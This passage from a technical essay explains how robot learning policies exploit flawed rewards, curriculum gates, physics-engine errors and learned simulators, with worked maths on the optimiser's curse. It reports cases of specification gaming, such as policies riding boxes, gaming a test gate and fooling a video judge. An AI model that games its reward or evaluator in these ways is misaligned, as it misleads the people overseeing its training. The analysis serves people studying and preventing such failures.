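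Ng and colleagues also proved that any kind of change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. However, potential-based shaping also preserves the original reward's flaws. If falling over produces the highest average speed, no potential will make walking score higher. Robot training episodes also end, so the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can favour some policies unless the designer sets the final potential to zero.

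Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potentials on a simulated humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023). Their baseline mainly rewarded the robot for matching a requested velocity. They then added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned leg joints. One version rewarded the robot for being in the right posture, while the other used potentials, which reward only getting closer to it. Potentials sped up learning only slightly but were much easier to tune. When the researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, high weights on the direct rewards improved posture but made running worse. The reward for an upright torso harmed running the most, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

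With the baseline reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards, and its episodes often ended early in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, and the policies trained with it scored slightly higher on the baseline reward. The inward-turned legs were therefore probably a poor local optimum, not the gait that maximizes the baseline reward. This conclusion is uncertain because the team dropped the discount from the potential terms to keep training stable, and the proof does not strictly cover that version.

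Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping. They started episodes at random points along the path of an already trained controller, so the arm sometimes began with the brick in hand or almost in place. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and every run learned the task within a million steps. This method removes the intermediate rewards that a policy might exploit, but it needs a demonstrator that can already do the task.

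### Survival bonuses and stopping rules

Rules about when an episode ends also affect what the reward is worth. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested such choices on simple simulated walkers, with ten runs for each setting. One was the bonus for staying up, known as the survival bonus. On a two-legged walker, a bonus of 1 gave the best gait. Without a bonus, the walker fell forwards, and with a bonus of 5, the same number as in the example walking reward, it balanced and never took a step. (The right size depends on the other weights, so 5 is not too large everywhere.)

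A large bonus discourages walking, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose walking earns 1 extra point per step, and a robot that tries to walk either falls at once and earns nothing or walks successfully for 100 steps. With a bonus of 5 points per step, standing still for 100 steps earns 500 points and walking earns 600, so trying to walk is worthwhile only if the chance of falling is below one in six. With a bonus of 1, standing still earns 100 points and walking earns 200, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of falling is below one in two. Early in training, when the robot's steps are clumsy, this difference can decide whether the policy ever learns to walk.

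Standing still is especially easy when the policy commands joint positions, because one constant set of targets holds the pose and collects the bonus. Reda and colleagues avoided this by starting training from widely varied poses, then returning to the usual start once the robot had a basic gait. Estimating future reward at time limits also improved the results, and Rudin's team later used the same method.

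Raising the motors' torque limit towards 1.6 times its default also increased the reward in experiments by Farzad Abdolhosseini, which Reda and colleagues summarise. Below a certain limit, the robot failed to walk at all. High limits tend to produce unnatural movement, so Reda and colleagues suggest starting with strong motors and weakening them during training. All these results come from simple characters, and most from a single learning algorithm, so the exact settings may not carry over to a modern humanoid.

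### Slow drift and a twisted waist

A reward with the right goal and general shape can still favour a slightly wrong movement. Bora examined this on a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall, whose policy controls eleven joints in the legs and waist. The reward for matching the requested speed has the same bell shape as the one Rudin's team used, with a width $\sigma$ of 0.5 metres per second. When the requested speed is zero, a robot drifting at speed $v$ receives $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$, so it still gets 0.85 of the maximum reward at 0.2 metres per second.

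Let $g(v)$ stand for every other effect of drifting on the robot's score. For example, stepping slightly forward may be easier than balancing on the spot. The total and its slope are

$$f(v)=e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}+g(v), \qquad f'(v)=-\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}+g'(v).$$

The bell curve is flat at its peak, $v=0$, so it adds nothing to the slope there and $f'(0)=g'(0)$. If $g'(0)$ is positive, meaning that a slight forward drift raises $g$, some forward speed scores higher than standing still.

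If the side benefit is $g(v)=0.5v$, the total peaks at about 0.064 metres per second. Halving the width of the bell cuts this drift to about 0.016, but no width removes it. A first-order (L1) penalty, which grows in proportion to speed, can remove it. Subtracting $\lambda|v|$ changes the slope just above zero to $g'(0)-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is larger than $g'(0)$, here 0.5, so a small drift now lowers the score. Bora's first policy crept forward every time the requested speed was zero. With an L1 penalty of weight 1.5, applied only in that situation, the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

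Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation for training on rough ground because the setting came from a different robot. With nothing in the reward to discourage it, the waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. The problem was not visible in the training log, where this policy scored better than Bora's later, corrected version. Its average reward was 27.4, against 25.7, and 2.8 per cent of its episodes ended in a fall, against 5.3 per cent.

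If the reward has no term for a joint, any slight advantage in turning it one way pushes it in that direction until something stops it, in this case the joint limit. A quadratic penalty $\mu(q-q_0)^2$ pulls the angle $q$ back towards a preferred value $q_0$, and keeps the joint off its limit $q_{\max}$ if the advantage per radian is less than $2\mu(q_{\max}-q_0)$. Bora eventually gave the waist a target angle to follow, which was zero half the time. The lower fall rate suggests that the twist may have helped the robot balance, so correcting it may have made the robot less stable.

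### When the target or the test is wrong

Bora argues that the same problem affects other numbers engineers rely on in training. One is a curriculum's gate, the rule that decides when a robot is ready for a harder level. In this case, the robot had to copy a leg-lifting motion that grew larger at each level. It passed a level if its joint-angle error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was less than 0.25 radians.

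The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. The logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. If one joint in ten misses by 1.03 radians for 30 per cent of the motion, it adds 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average. That joint alone would have had to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, to fail the test. The gate raised the level seven times, about as fast as its settings allowed, and never blocked an increase. A rule against falling did not help either, because a robot can easily stay upright with both feet on the ground.

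Bora's replacement gate uses the largest error among the joints that should move. It also requires the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to carry less than 1 newton for part of the motion. The force condition matters because random variation in the commands had tipped the foot onto its toe during training, which brought an earlier measure of foot height to 61 to 69 per cent of its target. When Bora switched off the variation, the foot never lifted. This failure does not strictly meet the formal definitions of reward hacking, since the gate was not part of the reward, but it had the same result, a good score without a leg lift.

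The robot also could not have held the leg-lifting pose, because Bora's hand-designed motion put its centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot. Seven changes to the reward, the starting poses and the exploration each affected the term they were aimed at, but none got the robot onto one leg. When a target motion is infeasible and falling is penalised, training settles on a feasible motion that the reward scores as close to the target. Here, the robot kept both feet down. Adding reward terms can only change which feasible motion training settles on.

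The repair was to tilt the supporting leg, which moves the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres per degree. A 20-degree tilt brings it within 0.02 metres of where it should be. When Bora played the repaired motion back with no learned corrections, the foot stayed clear of the ground throughout. A policy that had to learn the tilt from the reward alone reached only 1 to 3 degrees. Bora therefore adds the repaired motion directly to the joint commands, and the policy learns only the corrections.

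The final test of a controller can also mislead. In one of Bora's tests, a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 per cent of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent. All the robots had started at the same moment, so each push caught them at the same point in their stride. With random timing, the share of walking robots that fell rose as expected, from 3 per cent at the weakest push to 47 per cent at the strongest. Bora's results come from one type of robot in simulation and a single training run, so they do not show how common such errors are, but the proof about drift does not depend on the robot.

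### Rewards written by language models

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model takes over the engineer's job of writing and revising rewards. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each one, gives the model the results, and prompts it for a revision. The model never sees the task's own reward. In one run of a system called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

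Rewards written this way typically score far higher than human-written ones. The benchmark compares six published systems and tests 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. An engineer who keeps changing weights can get stuck in the same way, as Bora did over seven attempts.

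Higher scores did not bring natural movement. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether the robot did the task and whether it did so as they expected. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 walking and crawling policies earned more than 75 per cent of the task's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another set of tasks, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

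Nine policies and two raters are not much evidence, and the raters were judging their own project. In a second test that relied less on their taste, the researchers hand-wrote simple controllers that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place. These scored about as high on the task's reward as the trained policies, so the fault was in the reward used as the benchmark. Even if a language model writes a new reward for training, the flaw still influences the result when the system keeps whichever candidate scores best on that benchmark. The study compares automated systems with one another, so it doesn't show whether engineers would have produced better gaits by hand.

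Some systems have no access to the benchmark score and instead use a vision-language model to judge the robot from video frames. This brings back the difficulty with the hovering hand. In the study, such a judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. People also have trouble judging robots from video. Their ratings of task completion correlated closely with the benchmark for tabletop tasks (0.78) but only weakly for the humanoid (0.26). Forward speed is hard to judge when the gait is poor, and contact force is hard to see at all.

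The researchers expect stronger systems to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Adding it requires judges who agree on what natural means. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot had done the task, but only 0.54 for whether it had done it naturally. They agreed most about the humanoid, where 70 of 73 ratings of the movement were zero.

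## Physics errors that a controller can exploit

Simulator exploits, unlike falling towers and a twisted waist, depend on errors in the physics. In *MuJoCo*, the early manual of a physics engine that many robotics researchers still use, Todorov explains that training needs accurate and stable physics "because optimizers automatically search for loopholes in the physics". Developers can remove loopholes caused by programming mistakes, but they can only reduce those caused by approximations that every simulator needs to run.

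### Energy from the time step

A physics engine simulates motion in short time steps of length $h$. It computes the forces at the start of each step and treats them as constant until the next. The simplest update rule, explicit Euler, uses the old velocity to update a body's position and the old force to update its velocity.

A weight on a spring without damping shows what goes wrong. Let $x$ be its displacement, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its angular frequency, which is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. The spring accelerates the weight at $-\omega^2 x$, so one step gives

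$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x.$$

The energy per kilogram is $E = \tfrac12(v^2+\omega^2x^2)$, and an ideal spring would keep it constant. After the step it is

$$E' = \tfrac12\left[(v-h\omega^2x)^2+\omega^2(x+hv)^2\right] = (1+\omega^2h^2)\,E,$$

because the terms in $xv$ cancel. The factor is greater than 1 wherever the weight happens to be, so the spring gains energy for as long as the simulation runs.

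Under explicit Euler, the energy a spring gains depends on how fast it oscillates. A common simulation rate is 240 steps a second, which *Assorted Pybullet notes to remember* gives as the default of the engine PyBullet. The figures here are for explicit Euler, not PyBullet, which uses a better rule. At this rate, a spring that oscillates once a second gains 0.07 per cent per step, or about 18 per cent in a second. A spring that oscillates 20 times a second gains 27 per cent per step, so after one oscillation, which takes 12 steps, it has 18 times its initial energy.

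Karl Sims's swimming creatures came from the same project as the falling towers. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the false energy this created drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Smaller parts can gain this energy faster. Halving every dimension of a solid part divides its moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) by 32. If the joint's stiffness stays the same, $\omega^2$ rises 32-fold, and so does the energy gain per second, which is roughly $\omega^2 h$ while $\omega h$ is small.

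A muscle-driven limb is not a free spring, so the formula explains why twitching helped but can't predict how fast the creatures swam. The system Sims eventually published used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the step. (The cheats survive on film: Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, lists a reel of "bloopers".)

Current engines avoid explicit Euler. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's present documentation, describes it only for teaching purposes and calls semi-implicit Euler strictly better and standard. The change is small. The engine updates the velocity first, then moves the body with the new velocity:

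$$v' = v - h\omega^2 x, \qquad x' = x + hv'.$$

For the same spring, substitution shows that $v^2+\omega^2x^2-h\omega^2xv$ now stays exactly constant. The true energy differs from this quantity only by the last term, so it rises and falls within each swing but doesn't grow from one swing to the next. For the 20-hertz twitch, the energy still varies widely, between 0.79 and 1.35 times a fixed value.

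The guarantee ends at $\omega h = 2$. At 240 steps per second, this limit corresponds to a spring frequency of about 76 hertz, and a faster spring diverges. DART, another robotics engine, uses the same rule, and its *Numerical Methods Primer* warns that large steps can cause instability with stiff springs and high-gain controllers. Doubling the gain $k_p$ of a PD controller multiplies $\omega$ by about 1.4.

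In 1999 and 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial engine, with PD controllers at the joints and steps of 0.05 seconds. At that step, even semi-implicit Euler would fail for springs above about 6 hertz. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports that some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve, and their parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped any creature that triggered too many of the engine's runtime warnings or moved implausibly fast. Without such checks, an exploding body could earn a high score for distance. They had similar trouble with other engines and thought any evolutionary system of this kind would need stability checks.

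Physics engines are much more stable now, but errors remain in some kinds of motion. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a fast-spinning object with unevenly distributed mass can gain energy if the engine handles gyroscopic forces explicitly, so the recommended method treats freely moving objects separately. The simulation of one complicated pendulum in the documentation quickly diverges under the recommended method, loses energy under a second method, and conserves energy well only under the engine's fourth-order method. A robot's legs and arms are also multi-joint pendulums, although they seldom swing so freely.

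In September 2026 MuJoCo added a method that keeps stiff springs stable at any step size, but it adds some damping. A policy can't draw energy from this damping, but it could come to rely on it, for instance to steady a limb that would keep shaking on a real robot. MuJoCo also lets users define damping with a polynomial, and some coefficients create false energy by pushing a joint along instead of slowing it down. The software doesn't check for such coefficients.

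### Contacts that return too much energy

A time step also lets bodies sink into each other. A foot that is touching the surface and moving down at 1 metre per second will be 10 millimetres underground after a step of 0.01 seconds, and the engine has to push it out. The simplest method is to apply a spring force that grows with depth.

Suppose the foot has a mass of 1 kilogram, the spring has a stiffness of 22,500 newtons per metre, and gravity and damping are negligible. At a depth of 10 millimetres, the spring force is 225 newtons. Over one 10-millisecond step, this force changes the foot's velocity from 1 metre per second downward to 1.25 metres per second upward, so the foot leaves the ground with 56 per cent more kinetic energy than it had before contact. If the same foot starts 4 millimetres higher, the engine first detects contact at a depth of 6 millimetres. The spring force then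 acts for two steps, and the foot leaves at 0.91 metres per second, with 17 per cent less kinetic energy than it had before contact.

The two landings differ only in where the foot was when the time step began. Over many random landings, energy gains and losses would partly offset each other, but a controller that timed its footfalls correctly could repeat the landing that gains energy. A shorter time step reduces the gain. At 0.005 seconds, a foot whose contact is first detected at the greatest possible depth leaves with only about 5 per cent more energy.

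Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered this error while evolving the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted the time step for each robot, using shorter steps for robots with many cells on the assumption that they were less stable. Lehman and colleagues recount that evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran in long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out, and the robots vibrated rapidly across the floor.

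Here the evolving body determined the size of the time-step error as well as exploiting it. In most simulators the time step is fixed, and a policy can only exploit whatever error results. The team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum number of cells and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

Other contact errors are bugs in the code. Sims's creatures, when selected for jumping, evolved to knock two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game *NERO*, where players train robots by evolution, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up walls. The game's developers traced this to a little-known bug in the engine and fixed it.

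Some false forces come from the command the designer gives the policy, not from the physics engine. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained the hide-and-seek players that had once carried away a wall. Each player is a sphere that moves by applying a force to itself, and it can grab objects or lock them in place. After the researchers fenced in the space, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps far away, and the researchers expected the contest to end there.

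After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of it and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" results from how the move command works rather than from a contact error. The command works whether or not the player is touching the ground, so a player that holds the box beneath it carries the box along. A person standing on a box can't do this, because pushing oneself forward means pushing the box backward. In the simulation, a player of mass $m$ that applies a force $F$ while holding a box of mass $M$ accelerates the pair at $F/(m+M)$, less any friction, and nothing receives the opposite push.

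Dharna and colleagues present surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, although Baker's team, whom they quote, attribute it to the mechanism that moves the players. A finer time step would therefore not stop surfing, but a rule that players can push themselves only while they touch the ground would.

The hiders exploited contact physics by pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which made it pass through the wall to where the seekers couldn't use it. The reward penalised players who went too far outside the play area, but the penalty didn't apply to ramps. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says exploits of an environment or its physics are "quite often the case". The players have no joints to control, so the simulator exploits in this experiment arose without any low-level motor control.

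MuJoCo now computes contact forces together with the other forces on a body, whereas a simple spring model uses only penetration depth and velocity. MuJoCo's documentation describes simulators with spring contacts as "perpetually in error-correction mode". MuJoCo itself allows a little penetration by design, since real materials deform, and it also has small errors. For example, an object can start to slide only if it also moves slightly away from the surface.

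Physics engines that model contacts as perfectly hard have to solve a mathematical problem with no known method that is fast in every case, so they use approximations. MuJoCo's developers, describing competing engines, call these approximations poorly documented. Each engine therefore simulates friction and impact differently, and a policy can adapt to one engine's version.

In modern simulators, a contact spring too stiff for the time step can cause a bounce like that of the foot described earlier. By default, MuJoCo's September 2026 method replaces such a spring with the stiffest one that doesn't rebound on impact.

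### A force that overflowed

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brake that stops an aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to be slow, but it found nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Because the evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bugs, he suspected the simulator.

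Lehman and colleagues explain that the solutions called for a braking force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, and a force of zero causes no stress.

A 16-bit counter works the same way. It holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest gives 0. If a program used such a counter to store a force in newtons, it would record 65,536 newtons as 0 and 65,636 newtons as 100.

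The error from a time step usually grows gradually as motion becomes more violent, but here the score gets worse as the force increases, until it suddenly becomes perfect. A search that started from a gentle brake and made small changes would have had to pass through a long series of bad scores. Feldt's solutions came so early that some of the first random controllers probably already commanded huge forces. How early they appeared was also the clue that something was wrong. Feldt's experience led to work on using evolution to find faults in software.

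### Idealised motors

A simulated motor often delivers any torque the policy commands, immediately and for as long as commanded. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti, 2019) points out that simulations typically leave out delays, the robot's flexibility, dry friction and the dynamics of the gears and shafts. These simulations also assume that a motor can follow commands however quickly the commands change. Many also leave out motor heating. These simplifications may do little harm for slow movements, but they make rapidly changing commands work much better in simulation than on a real robot.

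Delay can turn a helpful command into a harmful one. Suppose a joint shakes with amplitude $A$ and angular frequency $\omega$, and the policy opposes the shaking with a torque of $k_d$ times the joint's velocity. If the torque arrives $\delta$ seconds late, it opposes the velocity the joint used to have. The average power it supplies is

$$P = -\tfrac12\,k_d\,A^2\omega^2\cos(\omega\delta).$$

Without a delay, the cosine is 1 and the torque removes energy. Once the delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle, the cosine becomes negative and the torque adds energy to the shaking. With a lag of 17 milliseconds, about that of the Minitaur robot, a quarter of a cycle corresponds to about 15 hertz, so a command that damps a 20-hertz shake in a simulator without delay makes it worse on the robot. The delay would hardly affect a 1-hertz sway.

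Friction and gears cause problems each time a command changes direction. Dry friction resists turning with a roughly constant torque, so small corrections may produce no movement. Backlash is the gap between gear teeth. After a reversal, the motor crosses this gap without load, and then the teeth collide. A policy that reverses its torque with every command, 50 times a second, could cause 50 impacts a second in each joint.

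A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat produced in its windings grows with the square of the current. A command that alternates between +20 and −20 newton-metres therefore heats the motor as much as a steady 20, although its average is zero. The torque a real motor can deliver also falls at high speed, but a simulator with one fixed torque limit lets a fast-moving joint push as hard as a stationary one.

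The example walking reward does little to discourage any of this. Its effort term penalises the square of each command, which is roughly proportional to motor heat, but ignores how quickly commands change. A humanoid that switches all 17 motors between full force in one direction and full force in the other loses 0.27 points per step, the same as if it held them steady at full force. An extra 0.22 metres per second of forward speed would offset that penalty.

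Bogdanovic and colleagues trained policies for a single leg with two joints, held so that it could only hop up and down. They explain that a policy can perform very well in simulation by changing its output quickly, but that on a real robot this can excite unwanted and possibly destabilising oscillations. They saw such oscillations in their first hardware experiments. Their training reward penalised abrupt torque changes, and they added a penalty for target positions that the joint couldn't reach by the next step. They argue that varying the simulator's parameters might not have helped, because this can't introduce an effect that the simulator doesn't model.

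Such a policy is a borderline case between a failed transfer and a simulator exploit. The simulated leg hops as intended, so a video of it would look normal. If smoother commands would have scored as well in the same simulator, the jitter is an accident of training. Otherwise, the policy scores higher because part of the physics is missing. The explanation by Bogdanovic and colleagues suggests the second case, but they don't report a comparison that would isolate the effect.

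### Simulators learned from recordings

A learned simulator, also called a world model, replaces the equations of motion with a neural network trained to predict what happens next. Researchers call the sequences it predicts imagined episodes. Developers can often reduce an error in a hand-written engine by shortening the time step or correcting a formula, but they can't fix a learned simulator this way. Its predictions are least reliable in situations missing from its training data, and a policy is likely to visit some of these during training.

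In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller entirely inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game *Doom*. The task was to survive while monsters threw fireballs. Dharna and colleagues quote Ha and Schmidhuber's account of a policy whose movements sometimes kept the monsters from firing for a whole episode. When a fireball began to form, the policy's movements made it disappear, which does not happen in the real game.

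Ha and Schmidhuber noted that their controller could read the network's internal state, as if a player had access to the game engine's memory. This made flaws easier to find, but their more general explanation was that the controller entered situations far from the training data, where the network's predictions were wrong. The controller moved a game character rather than a robot's joints, so this kind of exploit doesn't require fine motor control.

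In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) looked for the same problem in the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D robot. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands, predicts the next state, and feeds that prediction back in to predict the one after. The policy trains on predicted sequences of 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 commands a second, and small errors can grow over those steps. Networks that Singh trained only to predict one step ahead were more accurate on that step, but after two seconds they had 2.6 times the error of networks trained on their own predictions.

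The system's developers had released one trained model and 200 seconds of simulated motion data, in which the robot trots on flat ground and never falls. Singh built new versions of the simulator, trained them on this data, and then trained policies inside them. In these rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics model of the robot, built in MuJoCo, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

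The lack of recorded falls affects the reward directly, because ending the episode early is part of the penalty for falling. The Robotic World Model uses a separate network to predict whether an episode has ended, and a recording without falls gave that network no examples of a fall to learn from. A policy trained in this model therefore loses almost no reward by falling. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases.

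That can't be the whole explanation, because the released model missed falls too. It predicted none of the eight it was tested on, yet some policies trained in it could walk. The difference may be how far the policies strayed from the recorded data. The failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from that data as those of the developers' own walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for a policy trained in the released model. A simulator that can't predict falls may do little harm if the policies trained in it stay close to ordinary walking.

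The developers' later version has a safeguard meant to keep policies there. It makes five predictions at once and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Singh rebuilt this version on the same recording and trained two policies. One stood still, and the other fell in every episode.

Singh also tried more varied data, using the physics model to generate 6 million transitions (pairs of consecutive states). About a quarter came from policies Singh had trained earlier, many of which fell, and others came from random motion. The new simulators predicted falls, but the policy trained in one of them exploited the safeguard instead. The penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the best policy was to end the episode immediately, and imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training. Singh partly blames insufficient training and mistakes in how the simulators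 weighted their errors.

The most useful result for engineers is about how to check a simulator before training a policy in it. The table compares the released model with two of Singh's new simulators on motion from the physics model. The first three columns show prediction error (lower is better), and the last shows how often the developers' walking policy fell when Singh ran it in each simulator.

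| Simulator | Error after 1 step | Error after 8 steps | Error after 100 steps | Imagined episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0% |
| 6 million transitions | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 23% |
| 6 million, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 39% |

The simulator in the last row is more accurate than the other two at all three distances, and a policy that can walk falls more often in it than in them. These errors measure how well a simulator follows recorded commands, so they are little evidence of its accuracy on the different commands a policy issues during training.

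Singh found the same mismatch after adjusting the released model to the new physics in small steps. All 18 adjusted copies predicted the next step and the next eight steps better than the original, but 13 of them produced policies that mostly failed to walk. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were among those 13. Running the developers' policy inside each simulator ranked the simulators much better. However, all the simulators descended from the released model, so this test may mainly have measured how far each had moved from it. The test also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

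The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and no policy ran on hardware. Singh's physics model stood in for the real world, but it has its own contact and motor errors. The results show that policies trained in one simulator failed in another, but not how those policies would have behaved on a real ANYmal. Singh trained everything on a 2017 laptop, which limited each policy to a short training run. Even the best policies from the released model fell in at least about a third of their episodes, while the developers' own policy fell once in 80 episodes.

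## Why search finds these flaws

A flaw in a reward or a simulator matters only if training returns a policy that exploits it. The usual explanation for why this happens is a short argument:

1. Some policies score highly without doing what the designer intended.
2. Search selects policies on their score alone.
3. Some of the unwanted policies are easier to reach than the intended one.
4. Search therefore tends to return unwanted policies.

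This argument doesn't assume that a policy understands its reward, though some language models appear to understand theirs. The conclusion is vague because "tends" could mean one training run in two or one in a thousand. There is also a serious objection to each premise.

### High scores that nobody intended

The falling towers and the twisted waist show that unwanted policies can score highly. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues gives a general reason to expect such policies, since almost any two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. But training may never come near those policies, so a flawed proxy can be harmless in practice.

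In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine flawed proxy rewards. For four of them, the true reward did not fall as the policy networks grew. One was from the video game *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. The proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the true reward did not fall. Although the proxy was harmless in normal play, some policies found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where they could earn the proxy reward by surviving without shooting.

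A stronger hypothesis, specific to simulators, is that the fittest solutions often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. Koos and colleagues proposed this in 2010, according to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), and therefore wanted to balance a controller's performance against how well it would transfer to a real robot. If they are right, exploits are more common among the top scorers than among policies in general.

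### Selection on score alone

Engineers watch the results and change the reward, so the whole process selects on more than the score. This helps, but when they apply the same check repeatedly, the process also selects for controllers that pass it, even if they are flawed.

Lehman and colleagues relay an anecdote from Charles Ofria, who studied small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. To stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria had the system measure each mutant's copying speed in a separate test and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

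Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs now evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster half the time. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent. An engineer who watches one video a week applies far less selection than an automatic test that runs thousands of times, so policies are less likely to adapt to the engineer's viewing than to the test.

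### How selection picks out errors

Choosing the highest score also favours errors in the score, even when the errors are random and average zero. Suppose a policy's score is $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the simulator's error. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Since quality and error vary equally, on average half of any high score is error:

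$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The best of 10 candidates scores on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.18 units, above the mean. About 1.1 units of this are quality and 1.1 are error. The best of 1,000 scores on average 3.24 standard deviations, or 4.58 units, above the mean, and its score in the simulator is about 2.3 units too high.

This is the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) described for business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the numbers, but the shortfall still shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Likewise, if the true quality of robot controllers had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the simulator's score for the top-scoring of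 1,000 controllers would be too high by only about 1.0.

Statisticians correct for the curse by shrinking estimates towards the average. According to a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis to do this, as did a paper published a year after theirs. In the robot example, the correction would halve every score. The engineer would then know what to expect from the winning policy, but the correction wouldn't change which policy wins.

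With bell-shaped errors, searching harder still finds a better robot. The best of 1,000 has a true quality of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the best of 10, though it falls short of its score of 4.58. The search still helps because a score that high is about 190 times as likely to come from quality and error of 2.29 each as from average quality and an error of 4.58. Errors like these can't explain a robot that vibrates across the floor instead of walking.

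When errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve, so a single huge error can account for a top score. For example, one candidate in 1,000 might trigger a physics bug that adds 20 points, even if these candidates are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

| Candidates tried | Winner's true quality without the bug | Chance that the winner uses the bug | Winner's average true quality with the bug |
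|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 1.1 |

A search through 100 candidates now produces a better robot on average than a search through 1,000. Quality recovers slightly at 10,000 because several candidates use the bug and the search can choose the best of them. If errors had a heavy tail with no upper limit, such as a power law, the winner's true quality would fall to the average of all candidates as the search grew. The table also assumes that a policy using the bug walks as well as any other, which is optimistic.

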